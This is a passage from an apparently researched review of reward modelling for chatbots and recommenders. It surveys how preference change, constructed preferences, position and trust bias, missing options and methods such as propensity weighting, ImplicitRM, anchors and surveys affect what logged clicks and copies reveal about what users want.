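Carroll and colleagues say that current chatbot training resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge answers after reading them, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed them. How long people have used an AI can also affect their judgement. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers usually collect preferences after single interactions, when an AI that seeks a relationship with the user is at its most appealing. It found that users grew to like more functional versions over time.

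The strictest of the eight objectives requires every possible version of the person to consider the system at least as good as having no system. Suppose the chatbot user first valued a short answer at 2 and a medium one at 1, and after a year valued them the other way round. Having no chatbot is worth 0 to both versions of the user. A chatbot that always gives short answers and one that always gives medium answers would both meet the objective. Neither is better for both versions, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them. Whether the reward model is distorted then depends on which version of the user the designers choose to serve.

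Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple and assume that designers know exactly how preferences will change. Real designers know less, so the choice can only be harder for them. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children whose preferences change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### Is there a true preference to recover?

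A more radical objection is that users often have no preference until someone asks for one. Psychologists have long argued that people construct many preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, there may be no existing preference behind the behaviour for a reward model to distort.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of this in PRISM and PluriHarms, two sets of human ratings collected for AI research. In PRISM, the same person's scores for nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about a fifth of cases. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, someone rated the harm of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although only the wording differed.

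These errors don't simply cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and excluding the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on everyone's ratings would be more lenient than one trained without those raters, perhaps only because some people had no firm view.

The evidence doesn't show that preferences are always constructed. When two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. In a group of 44 inconsistent PRISM ratings, they classified 57% as reflecting no real preference, but the group was small and the labels depended on how the researchers read the content.

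*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that rewording the question people were asked, or training them beforehand, made their stated preferences better fit the learner's formula for human choice. The researchers recommend this as a way to improve reward learning, but it also means a good fit doesn't prove the formula describes how people choose without such influence.

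One reply is that some unstable preferences are real but undiscovered. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) shows that people who learn rationally from a narrow range of experience can make shifting and inconsistent judgements. Someone who has seen only careful long answers and careless short ones can't tell whether she dislikes brevity or carelessness. A careful short answer would help her find out, but more answers of the same two kinds would not. In this account, the reward model makes the same mistake as the user because both have learned from the same limited options.

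Others use informed preference as the standard, meaning what a person would want with good information and time to think. A reward model is then distorted if it departs from what the better-informed user would choose. This standard recognises that people make mistakes and act on impulse against their own wishes, but nobody can observe the informed user directly. A designer who claims to know what that user wants has chosen a privileged reward, which has the drawback that Carroll and colleagues describe.

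It is easier to test what people would choose from a wider set of options. If a reward model ranks medium answers above short ones, but most users pick short as soon as both are available, its ranking is wrong for that set of options. This is true even if users form their preference only when they choose, so the ranking can be distorted even if users had no fixed preference beforehand. However, someone who has adapted to medium answers may still pick them out of habit, and adding a fourth option might change the result again.

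Preference may also be the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, accepts that people construct their preferences but argues that they do so from their values, norms and reasons. Preferences are therefore useful evidence about those deeper commitments, but satisfying preferences should not be an AI's ultimate aim. The paper suggests basing an AI's aims on its social role, and distinguishing whether something is good of its kind from whether it is best all things considered. For example, a user might think a four-paragraph answer is a good essay but a bad reply to a quick question.

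On this view, developers would be wrong to treat a reward model's score as the goal, even if the model predicted every choice from a complete set of options. But someone still has to decide what a chatbot's role requires. If developers decide that a good assistant is always thorough, the user who wants two sentences will be no better off.

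## Statistical corrections to logged behaviour

The company in the four-round example could have stopped its chatbot drifting towards medium answers by dividing the number of copies for each length by the number of times it offered that length. Search engineers have used a more general version of this correction for about a decade. People don't look at every link on a page, so the engineers estimate how likely people were to see each link and adjust its click count accordingly. Researchers have since applied similar reasoning to reward models for chatbots.

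### Dividing clicks by the chance of being seen

Suppose people click on a link whenever they see it and find it relevant, but they see the fifth link on a page only 20% of the time. If the fifth link gets 60 clicks in 1,000 searches, it would have received 60 / 0.2 = 300 clicks had everyone seen it. The top link, which everyone sees, gets 250 clicks, so it is slightly less relevant than the fifth link despite getting about four times as many clicks.

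Propensity weighting corrects click data for the chance that a user sees a link, which is called the link's propensity. If 20% of users see the fifth link, its propensity is 20%. If a is the propensity and R is the relevance, meaning the chance that someone who sees the link finds it relevant, then P(click) = aR, and dividing P(click) by a recovers R.

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) turned this into a way of training search engines. They proved that the corrected figures are right on average, provided users have some chance of seeing every relevant item. A short answer that the chatbot never offers doesn't meet this condition.

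Engineers can measure propensities with a small experiment. For a week, on a search engine for scientific articles, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with the one at a random position among the first 21. The top document was the same wherever it appeared, so a fall in its click rate measured how much less often people looked further down. The propensity in the least visible positions was about 12% of that at the top.

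They then trained two ranking systems on about 7,200 clicks, one with these weights and one without. They compared the two by mixing their results on the same page and counting which system's links got more clicks. The weighted system won 95 of these comparisons, lost 60 and tied 102. Against the engine's existing hand-tuned ranking, it won 87, lost 48 and tied 83. In simulations, the weighted system kept improving with more clicks, while the unweighted one hardly improved.

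Inverse propensity weighting is less reliable for items that people rarely see. If an item's propensity (its chance of being seen) is 1%, a single click on it counts as a hundred, and a few accidental clicks can distort the ranking. Engineers usually deal with this by "clipping", or raising every propensity below some limit to that limit. This makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the bias.

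### When trust adds clicks

Dividing by the propensity makes up for clicks that are missing because nobody saw the link. It doesn't remove clicks that people make only because they trust the ranking. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, handle both problems by adding a term:

P(click) = aR + b

The estimate of a link's relevance is the average of (click − b)/a over all the times the link appeared. Here "click" is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, b is the chance that someone clicks an irrelevant link in that position, and a is how much that chance rises if the link is relevant.

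Suppose everyone sees the first link and half of people see the second. Of those who see the first link, 95% click if it's relevant and 35% click even if it isn't. For the second link, the figures are 95% and 15%. So a is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.6 for the first position and 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.4 for the second, while b is 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. (These numbers are close to ones that Vardasbi and colleagues used in simulations, which they based on earlier measurements of real users.)

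| | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Clicks per 1,000 searches | 530 | 235 |
| Click rate divided by the chance of being seen | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| (click rate − b)/a | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Propensity weighting narrows the gap but still puts the less relevant link first. To get from 0.53 to the true 0.30, an engineer would have to divide by about 1.77, a number that depends on the relevance the engineer is trying to estimate. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that weighting alone can't correct for trust except in special cases that are very unlikely to occur in practice.

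Subtracting b lowers a link's score slightly each time it appears without a click, and lowers it most in positions where people click because they trust the ranking. In simulations, the method came close to the best possible ranking when people's attention fell off gradually down the page. When attention fell off steeply, the ranking was still improving after eight million clicks. With fewer than about a million clicks, the method did no better than the simpler ones, and sometimes slightly worse.

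### What companies use now

Many companies now use neural networks called additive two-tower models, in which the correction is part of the training. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, cite examples from YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex. One network, the relevance tower, scores the item itself. The other, the bias tower, scores the circumstances, such as the item's position and whether the user is on a phone. The model adds the two scores to get the log odds of a click:

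log odds of a click = relevance score + bias score

Once training is over, the company ranks items with the relevance tower alone.

A two-tower model cannot always separate the effect of an item's quality on clicks from the effect of its position. If an item only ever appears at the top, raising one tower's score and lowering the other's by the same amount predicts the same clicks. Hager and colleagues show that the model can separate the two effects if some items appear in more than one position, or if similar items appear in different positions, so that comparisons link all the positions.

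The older model, in which the chance of a click is position times relevance, has the same problem. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives an example with two rankings of four items, A-B-C-D and B-A-D-C. A and B each appear in first and second place, and if everyone sees the top link, the clicks determine their relevance, which is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. C and D only trade third and fourth place, so the clicks establish only that C is twice as relevant as D. C's relevance could be 1, making it the best of the four, or 0.4, well below A and B. More clicks on the same two rankings wouldn't determine C's relevance, but showing C in second place would.

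Earlier studies found that two-tower models got worse as the system that collected the clicks got better, which is a problem for companies that keep improving their systems. According to Hager and colleagues, the existing ranking does no harm if the model describes users perfectly and has enough variety to learn from. But if the model is wrong about users, and more wrong in some positions than in others, the existing ranking can amplify its errors. A model that ignores how good the other results are could easily make such errors, because people click differently on a page of poor results.

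It's also hard to tell how far to trust a corrected score. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) point out in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* that the leading methods give one best estimate for each item, even though many different values could explain the clicks equally well. Their own network gives a range of plausible values for every item and position, with a probability for each value. They present these ranges as a useful approximation, since training could in theory shrink each one to a single point. The ranges also rest on the assumption that clicks depend only on position and relevance, so a narrow range doesn't rule out accommodation.

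### Why poor alternatives defeat the correction

Propensity weighting and the trust correction both adjust each click separately and then average the results. Oosterhuis proved in 2022 that any method of this kind can be unbiased only if P(click) = aR + b, where R is the item's relevance, and a and b depend on how the system displayed the item, not on R.

The core of the proof is short. Take an item that always appears in the same way. The method gives each appearance one number, c, if the user clicks and another, n, if the user doesn't. The average over many appearances is:

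n + P(click) × (c − n)

The average is a straight-line function of the chance of a click, so it can equal R for every value of R only if the chance of a click is also a straight-line function of R. Unlimited data doesn't remove this requirement, because Oosterhuis also shows that such a method reaches the right answer in the long run only if it was unbiased to begin with.

He then describes a plausible kind of behaviour that doesn't follow a straight line. A user looks at everything on offer and chooses one item with a probability proportional to its relevance:

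P(choose item) = R / (R + total relevance of its rivals)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with R in place of exp(u). The table shows how often people would choose an item when the alternatives are poor and when they are better.

| Relevance of the item | Rivals total 0.1 | Rivals total 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 50% |

When the rivals are poor, the first doubling of relevance adds 17 percentage points, the next adds 13 and the last adds 9. If the relationship were linear, each doubling would add twice as much as the one before.

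An item with a relevance of 0.2 gets 67% of choices beside poor rivals and 20% beside better ones, although users think equally well of it in both cases. Beside poor rivals, it is even chosen more often than an item four times as relevant is beside better ones. Everyone in the example sees every option and nobody trusts the ranking, so a propensity or trust term has nothing to correct. In this simple case of accommodation, people choose the weak item because the alternatives are worse, just as the chatbot's users choose four paragraphs over two pages. The students who clicked on less relevant links when Google's results were in reverse order may have been doing something similar.

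Using a different value of *a* for each set of rival items would not fix the method. The correct value is 1 divided by the total relevance of all the items on offer, including the item being scored, so an engineer would already need to know the relevance they are trying to estimate.

Clicks can sometimes be corrected even when they depend on the other items. If a user reads down the page and stops at the first link that looks good, the chance of a click on the fourth link is its relevance times the chance that the user passed over the first three. That second factor depends only on the other links, so the chance of a click is proportional to the fourth link's relevance and a correction is possible. Where the relationship is curved instead, the curve matters less when there are many options. If the relevance of an item's rivals adds up to 10, doubling the item's own relevance from 0.2 to 0.4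 raises its share of choices from 2.0% to 3.8%, which is nearly in proportion. The distortion is largest when people have only a few options, such as two chatbot drafts.

### Modelling the whole choice

The theorem doesn't cover methods that fit a formula to each choice as a whole, taking into account all the options the user had. In the example, people chose the item twice as often as its poor rivals but only a quarter as often as the better ones. Such a method could use both comparisons to put all the items on one scale, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 (or any other numbers in the same proportions), so the 67% would no longer be mistaken for enthusiasm.

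Two-tower models can do this too if the bias tower takes the other items into account, as in some recent versions that Hager and colleagues mention. When people choose in proportion to relevance, the odds of choosing an item are its relevance, R, divided by the total relevance of its rivals. The log odds are therefore log R minus the log of that total, which is exactly a relevance score plus a bias score. The relevance tower could in principle learn log R, provided the same item, or similar ones, had appeared beside rivals of different quality.

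Such methods come with much weaker guarantees. Oosterhuis shows that a model of this kind finds the true relevance in the long run only if no other values fit the data as well, which depends on the rankings users happened to see. There's no general way to check this for large neural networks. But he found no clear limit on the kinds of behaviour these models could correct for, and he notes that one of them outperformed the click-by-click corrections in a real recommender. He suggests that the field stop calling its methods "unbiased" and settle for reducing bias where it can't be removed.

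A model of the whole choice still needs an accurate record of the options each person chose from. With that record, it can remove the undeserved credit a mediocre option gets from appearing beside worse ones, but it can't identify what people would have preferred to everything on the list.

### Separating liking from acting

Chatbot logs have a further problem, which is that people often like an answer and do nothing about it. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose in their paper on unbiased reward modelling, tries to correct for this. Several of the researchers work for Xiaohongshu, one of the apps whose users Li and colleagues interviewed. They use copying as their example and treat it as the product of two hidden facts:

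copied = liked × inclined to act

Each factor is either 1 or 0, so a copy appears in the log only if the user liked the answer and was inclined to act on it. This sorts responses into four groups:

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | Copied | Not copied |
| Not liked | Not copied | Not copied |

The three groups without a copy look the same in the log, so ImplicitRM estimates how likely each response is to belong to each group. It uses two small neural networks, one to predict whether users like a response and one to predict whether they are inclined to act.

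Suppose the first network gives two answers a 60% chance of being liked. One answers a factual question, where the second network puts the chance of acting at 90%. The other is part of a casual chat, where it puts the chance at 5%. The user copies neither. For the factual answer, the probability that the user liked it anyway is:

0.6 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 13%

The same calculation gives 59% for the chat, so the missing copy counts heavily against the factual answer but hardly at all against the chat. Training alternates between calculating these probabilities from the current networks and adjusting both networks to fit them.

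Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which people or AI models had rated responses. They split the ratings at the median into liked and not liked, then hid some of the likes to imitate users who don't act. They measured success by R-squared, the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions account for.

| Dataset | Treating every missing copy as a dislike | Best other method tested | ImplicitRM |
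|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Older techniques that allow for missing positives achieved most of the improvement over the naive method, but ImplicitRM did better on all three datasets. Both parts of the method contributed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R-squared fell to 0.68 when the researchers ruled out the group that liked a response without copying it, and to 0.65 when they stopped the method from learning who was inclined to act. They also used the reward models to train two chatbots for safety. On one test of harmful requests, a chatbot trained with ImplicitRM scored 0.88 for safety, compared with 0.77 for one trained with the naive reward model.

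These results come from simulated users whose chance of acting depended on whether the rating was high or low. The problem that inspired the method is harder, because the chance of acting also varies between factual and casual conversations. In real logs, it would also be harder to separate how many people like an answer from how often those people act. If people copy 30% of a certain kind of answer, it could be that 60% like it and half of those copy it, or that everyone likes it and 30% copy it. Search engineers can separate the two factors by moving an item to another position. ImplicitRM has nothing comparable to move, because both of its networks make their predictions from the same prompt and response. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if its group probabilities are correct, but the log alone can't confirm that they are.

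ImplicitRM is designed to correct false negatives. It treats every copy as proof that the user liked the response, but accommodation makes that doubtful. The simulation couldn't reveal this problem because no low-rated response in it was ever copied.

Statistical correction can even make settling for an answer look more like approval. Suppose users copy 72% of medium-length answers because they can't get short ones, and the method attributes this to a 90% chance that a user likes an answer and an 80% chance that a user who likes it copies it. The method will then count all the copied answers as liked, along with 64% of the uncopied ones, on the assumption that those users liked the answer but didn't bother to copy it. Some of them may have left it uncopied because they wanted a shorter one.

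Wang and colleagues list the assumption about copies as a limitation and suggest that later work could allow for noisy positives, such as misclicks. Misclicks are the easier case because they are random noise.

### Dropping choices that are hard to learn

In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to remove false positives, the clicks and purchases that people regret, from recommender data without asking users anything. They noticed that early in training, a neural network's predictions fit these cases worse than the rest. Later the network memorises them, and the difference disappears.

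The paper proposes two ways to use this early difference. The first drops the clicks that currently fit worst, gradually increasing the share dropped from zero to a fixed limit. The second keeps every click but gives less weight to those that fit badly. In its strongest setting, a click to which the network assigns a 90% probability keeps 90% of its weight, and one assigned 10% keeps 10%.

The researchers tested both methods, dropping clicks and reducing their weight, on news articles, books and local businesses such as restaurants. They counted a news click as a false positive if the reader left within ten seconds, and an interaction with a book or business as a false positive if the user rated it below 3 out of 5. They removed these cases from the test data but left them in the training data. Averaged over the three datasets, dropping clicks improved three recommenders by 5% to 13%, and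 reducing their weight improved the recommenders by 2% to 14%.

In one test on book purchases, the method removed nearly half of the false positives, but most of the purchases it dropped were genuine. Only about 7% of the purchases were false positives to start with, and a dropped purchase was about twice as likely to be a false positive as one picked at random.

Wang and colleagues assume that false positives are a minority, and say that the data would otherwise be unsuitable for training a recommender. They report the smallest improvement on the news data, where 59% of clicks were false positives by their definition, although that dataset was also the smallest.

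The method drops choices that the network fits badly, so it depends on mistakes being irregular. Someone who buys a book because of a misleading cover behaves unlike other people with the same tastes, so the purchase is hard to predict. But if everyone who wants a short answer settles for a medium one, the network will learn this pattern early and fit it well, and the method will keep those choices. It may instead drop the few short answers that users managed to get and copy, which are the best evidence in the log that people want shorter answers.

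The test data wouldn't show this either. A reader who spends three minutes on a dull article because the others look worse passes the ten-second rule, and so does a diner who gives three stars to the only restaurant open.

### Learning what each person's signals mean

With all the methods so far, the designer decides in advance that a click or a copy is a good sign. Interaction-grounded learning is an attempt to infer what each signal means, which could help with people who skip songs they like or never press a like button. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to allow for users who express themselves differently from one another.

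Their system assumes that a user is satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied with each item, and never observes which. It looks at the user's reaction and tries to guess which item the user was reacting to. If a person skips everything at random, a skip is no help in guessing. If she skips mainly one kind of item, a skip gives that item away, so she probably feels strongly about it. The rule is to infer a strong feeling whenever:

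P(item | reaction, user) > 2 × P(item | user)

The threshold of 2 comes from an assumption that people are indifferent more than half the time when the system shows them items at random. Under this assumption, a reaction that expresses indifference can at most double the probability that a particular item was shown, so a reaction that more than doubles it must express satisfaction or dissatisfaction. To tell those two apart, the system needs at least one signal that is definitely negative, such as a dislike button. It then learns which other signals occur with the same items.

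In a simulation, dissatisfied users pressed dislike 20% of the time and skipped the other 80%. The system learned that a skip meant dissatisfaction without being given that rule. A simpler version with only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, kept switching between pleasing users and annoying them, because both produced strong reactions.

Maghakian and colleagues also tested the method on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The three-state version got about 7% more clicks, 3% more likes and 7% more dislikes than the existing system, which used a carefully hand-tuned reward. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance. The two-state version was clearly worse, with 34% more dislikes. Matching a hand-tuned reward without hand-tuning is a useful result, especially as the existing reward drew on about ten times as much data. But the researchers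 couldn't observe satisfaction directly, so they had to judge the method by the same kinds of signal it was designed to interpret.

The method also assumes that a user's reaction depends only on how she feels about an item, not on which item it is, and that each reaction belongs to only one of the three states. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real data break the second assumption, since people sometimes press the wrong button. The method would also go wrong if people pressed dislike on videos they enjoy to confuse the algorithm, because dislikes are the one signal it takes as given.

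Accommodation breaks the second assumption more systematically, because users copy answers they are settling for just as they copy answers they like. Suppose a chatbot can write in ten styles, none of them short, and uses each equally often. A user who wants two sentences mostly copies answers in the most compact style, so the probability that an answer is in that style rises from 10% to 40% given that she copied it. This is well above the 20% needed to infer a strong feeling, and she hasn't pressed dislike, so the system classifies her as satisfied. Correcting this would require a signal that people send only when they are settling. One possible signal is that she pastes the answer into an email and deletes all but two sentences, but the chatbot's log usually ends with the copy.

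## Learning more by changing the options or asking users

Engineers can't learn from a log how much people value an answer that nobody offered them, however skilfully they correct it. To find out, a company has to collect new evidence, either by offering the answer and seeing who takes it or by asking people what they would have liked.

### Offering the short answer

The learner that wrongly assumed three lengths were available became 98.6% certain of a falsehood after five choices, which left the truth at odds of about 1 to 72. Suppose the chatbot now really does offer a short answer alongside the medium and long ones. A user who wants short answers will pick one about 67% of the time, while a user who likes medium answers best would do so only 21% of the time. Each short pick multiplies the odds of the truth by 0.665 / 0.212, or 3.14. The user's other picks still multiply them by 0.425.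 On a logarithmic scale, the average effect of a choice is:

0.665 × ln 3.14 + 0.335 × ln 0.425 = 0.47

The odds in favour of the truth therefore grow by a factor of about 1.6 per choice on average. The learner needs about nine choices to get back to even odds, and about ten more to become 99% certain of the truth. Undoing the mistake takes nearly twice as many choices as making it did.

Exploration of this kind can mean showing users answers they like less. Suppose the chatbot shows one answer at a time, and the user either copies it or leaves, which is worth 0. Users who want short answers and users who like medium answers best both copy medium answers 73% of the time, so the company can't tell them apart by showing medium answers. Users who want short answers copy 88% of the short ones they get, while users who like medium answers best copy 50%, because a short answer is also worth 0 to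 them. If everyone liked medium answers best, the company could establish this with 99% confidence by showing about 11 short answers, and it would lose only two or three copies. If everyone wanted short answers, the trial would increase the number of copies.

Real exploration takes more trials than this, because tastes differ between users and length is only one feature of an answer. Ten features with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. Exploration can also drive users away, since someone who gets a useless answer just before a deadline may leave for good. A company can limit the damage by exploring on one request in a hundred, but then it needs about 1,100 requests to show 11 short answers.

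### Getting people to notice an option

An option on the screen can still mislead a learner if users don't look at it. Suppose users overlook the short answer half the time, but the learner assumes they always see it. Whenever they overlook it, they choose between medium and long, and the learner multiplies the odds of the truth by 0.425 as before. The average factor per choice is then 0.83, so the learner grows more certain of the falsehood even though the short answer is on the screen. The evidence favours the truth only if users notice the short answer more than about 64% of the time. Engineers can't assume they will. About half of the blind participants who learned to ask Be My AI for "less detail" never did so at home.

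Page design can make options easier to examine. In *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) analysed data from 444 of the 578 people they recruited online. Each person picked a film they would like to watch then from a set of 1,155, and did so again with a different set of 1,155. Some versions of the page showed a film's description when the mouse rested on its poster, while others showed it only when people clicked a button. The researchers also varied how much text appeared with each poster.

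The researchers counted a click for details, or a hover of at least two seconds, as a positive signal. When descriptions opened on hovering, the number of these signals per session rose by 48% on pages that showed only posters (from 3.34 to 4.93) and by 36% on pages with more text (from 3.59 to 4.89). The paper gives 32% and 27%, which are the differences divided by the higher counts. Participants later rated how much they wanted to see some of the films, and these ratings matched the signals about equally well on every version of the page. Most participants also preferred hovering.

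The new design made films easier to inspect, but people browsed about as many as before and took about as long to decide. Some of the extra signals may reflect the design itself, since people have a reason to keep the mouse still when a description opens on its own. The change could help a user who would have skipped a good film to avoid a click, but not one whose favourite film is 200 places further down or missing from the catalogue.

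### "None of these"

Exploration covers only the options engineers have thought of. They could test chatbot answers of every length from one sentence to ten pages and might never learn that the user wanted a diagram. A "none of these" button lets users report that what they want is missing, even when the company doesn't know what that is.

Whether users press the button depends on what they expect to happen next. Suppose it appears beside a medium-length draft and a long one, and pressing it just closes both, which is worth 0 to everyone. Users who want short answers give each draft the same value as users who like medium ones do. Both groups therefore press the button equally often, and the learner finds out nothing about short answers.

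Now suppose the button lets people ask for any length, and the extra effort takes 0.5 off the value of what they get. Pressing it is worth 1.5 to someone who wants a short answer, but only 0.5 to someone who would ask for a medium one again. By the Boltzmann formula, the first user presses it 55% of the time and the second 31%. The odds of the truth grow by a factor of about 1.13 per choice, much slower than the 1.6 from putting a short answer on the screen, but the company doesn't have to guess in advance which length people want.

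Users who have already decided that chatbots ramble have little reason to press the button. They don't expect another attempt to be better, so they keep picking the medium draft. A user who does press it may mean that the drafts were too long, badly written or wrong. A text box would help to separate these complaints if people filled it in.

### Changing the question

Engineers can also change how people compare the options they have, by rewording the question or training people to compare options the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. In experiments for *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the scoring rules of a simple game and asked them to compare short stretches of a delivery vehicle's route. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

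One formula assumes that people prefer the stretch that earns more points. Another assumes they prefer the stretch with the better decisions, so a vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may lose the comparison. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers instead asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage answers that fit the first formula, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage answers that fit the second.

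With nine people per question, only the wording about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift towards its formula. On another map, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, a question written to encourage one formula moved people significantly towards a different one. Training had stronger effects, but training in the decision-making formula didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because it tired people out. A better fit to a formula also didn't guarantee a better inferred reward. After people trained in the points formula, the rewards the learner inferred from them produced good routes less often than those it inferred from untrained people.

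This method addresses a mismatch between people's answers and the learner's formula, but it doesn't address missing options. Someone comparing a medium draft with a long one can't choose a short one, however an engineer words the question. A "no preference" button doesn't help either, because learners usually count that answer as half a win for each option, whether both are good or bad.

### Anchoring clicks to a trusted signal

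Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used one signal they trusted, called the anchor, to interpret all the others. Their anchor was the "See less often" button on Twitter notifications, which they assumed users never press on notifications they value.

Some invented numbers show the basic idea. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on only 0.1% of the notifications they reply to, then 0.1 / 2, or 5%, of those notifications were unwanted. A reply would therefore indicate value 95% of the time:

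P(not valued | reply) = P(button | reply) / P(button | not valued)

People often open a notification to see what it is before they complain about it, so clicks and complaints go together for a reason unrelated to whether they value the notification. Milli and colleagues assumed a 50% chance that a user values a notification. In a model that ignored this habit of looking first, a click lowered the chance to 32%. When they included the habit, a click raised it to 65%, watching a video to 77%, clicking a link to 84% and replying to 93%.

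To make this correction, they had to estimate how often people click on notifications they do and don't value. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people clicked on 4% of the random ones and 10% of the chosen ones, they must have clicked on 16% of those they valued, because 10 is the average of 4 and 16. The researchers call this method rough. An algorithm trained to attract clicks may raise the click rate without sending anything more valuable.

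The method makes three assumptions about the anchor button. First, whatever else people have done, their chance of pressing it must depend on whether they value the item. Second, pressing it must not affect the other behaviour in the model, which is reasonable if the press is usually the last thing people do. Third, a press must mean the same thing whether or not they opened the notification first. The researchers rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, much as Meta's users gave hearts to say goodbye.

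Milli and colleagues checked whether the ranking of signals looked sensible, but didn't compare the scores with what users said they valued. The 93% for replies is somewhat doubtful, since people also reply in anger, and the later Twitter audit found that ranking by engagement favoured angry political tweets that people didn't want.

The anchor suits notifications because getting no notification is an acceptable alternative for everyone. Pressing the button means the notification was worse than nothing. A user who settles for a medium draft has no reason to press such a button, because the draft is better than nothing. The model would then count the lack of a complaint in the draft's favour.

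### Return visits

People may come back to an app long after the impulse from their last visit has faded. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using these later visits to work out which content was useful. In their model, every past visit adds to the rate at which a person returns:

return rate = μ + Σ [a₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + a₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over past visits, s is the time since each one, and μ is a constant base rate. On average, a visit triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through usefulness. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly these two effects fade. The key assumption is that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

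Suppose an evening of celebrity gossip has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, with β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day. Impulse accounts for 78% of the evening's remaining pull after half a day, but only 4% after two days. A learner can therefore estimate how tempting and how useful each kind of content is by comparing what people saw before early and late returns.

The paper proves that unlimited data would separate the two effects if visits contain enough variety of content and what people see does not depend on when they visited before. A recommender that adapts after every visit could easily break the second condition.

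All the tests used simulated users. Choosing items by their estimated usefulness gave these users the most useful content possible, while choosing by engagement gave them about half as much value when temptation and usefulness conflicted even slightly. But one test in *System-2 Recommenders* used about a million visits by a single user. A person who opens the app ten times a day would need 280 years to make that many visits. The paper suggests pooling data from people who behave alike.

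The method also failed to separate temptation from usefulness when the two faded at the same rate, which could happen with real habits. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people paid to cut down were still using the apps less several weeks later, so the effects of impulsive use can last. The paper describing the method leaves long-term addiction out of its model.

A return visit is also poor evidence when people have no good alternative, because it shows only that they preferred the app to their other options. An employee whose company pays for one chatbot will return to it whether or not its answers help, so a model can't learn from her visits which answers helped. On TikTok, return visits might depend on the content and still mislead. A post that makes a student afraid of missing out could bring her back for days, and the model would treat those visits as evidence that the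 post was useful.

Companies can avoid the wait by asking people whether they expect to return. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked users of a large social media platform this question straight after a video, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding the answer to a model that already used detailed behavioural data raised its accuracy in predicting next-day returns from 78% to 83%. In separate surveys, they asked whether the video had been worth people's time or matched their interests, but neither answer improved the predictions significantly.

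Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that their question measures something the others don't. The result could also mean that return visits are weak evidence of whether a video was worth someone's time, since knowing that it was doesn't help to predict a return. The link would probably be weak in any case, because a single video is a small part of anyone's day. When the team used predicted answers to rank videos in a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

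### Training on surveys

Several platforms now train their rankings on what people say about individual videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a good match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a live test with more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

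These results are among the best for any remedy, because Meta measured what people said as well as what they did. But it has survey answers for only a tiny fraction of views and has to predict the rest, partly from its existing predictions of behaviour. If the model has the same data about two viewers, it will give them the same score, even if one is delighted and the other is watching the best of a dull selection.

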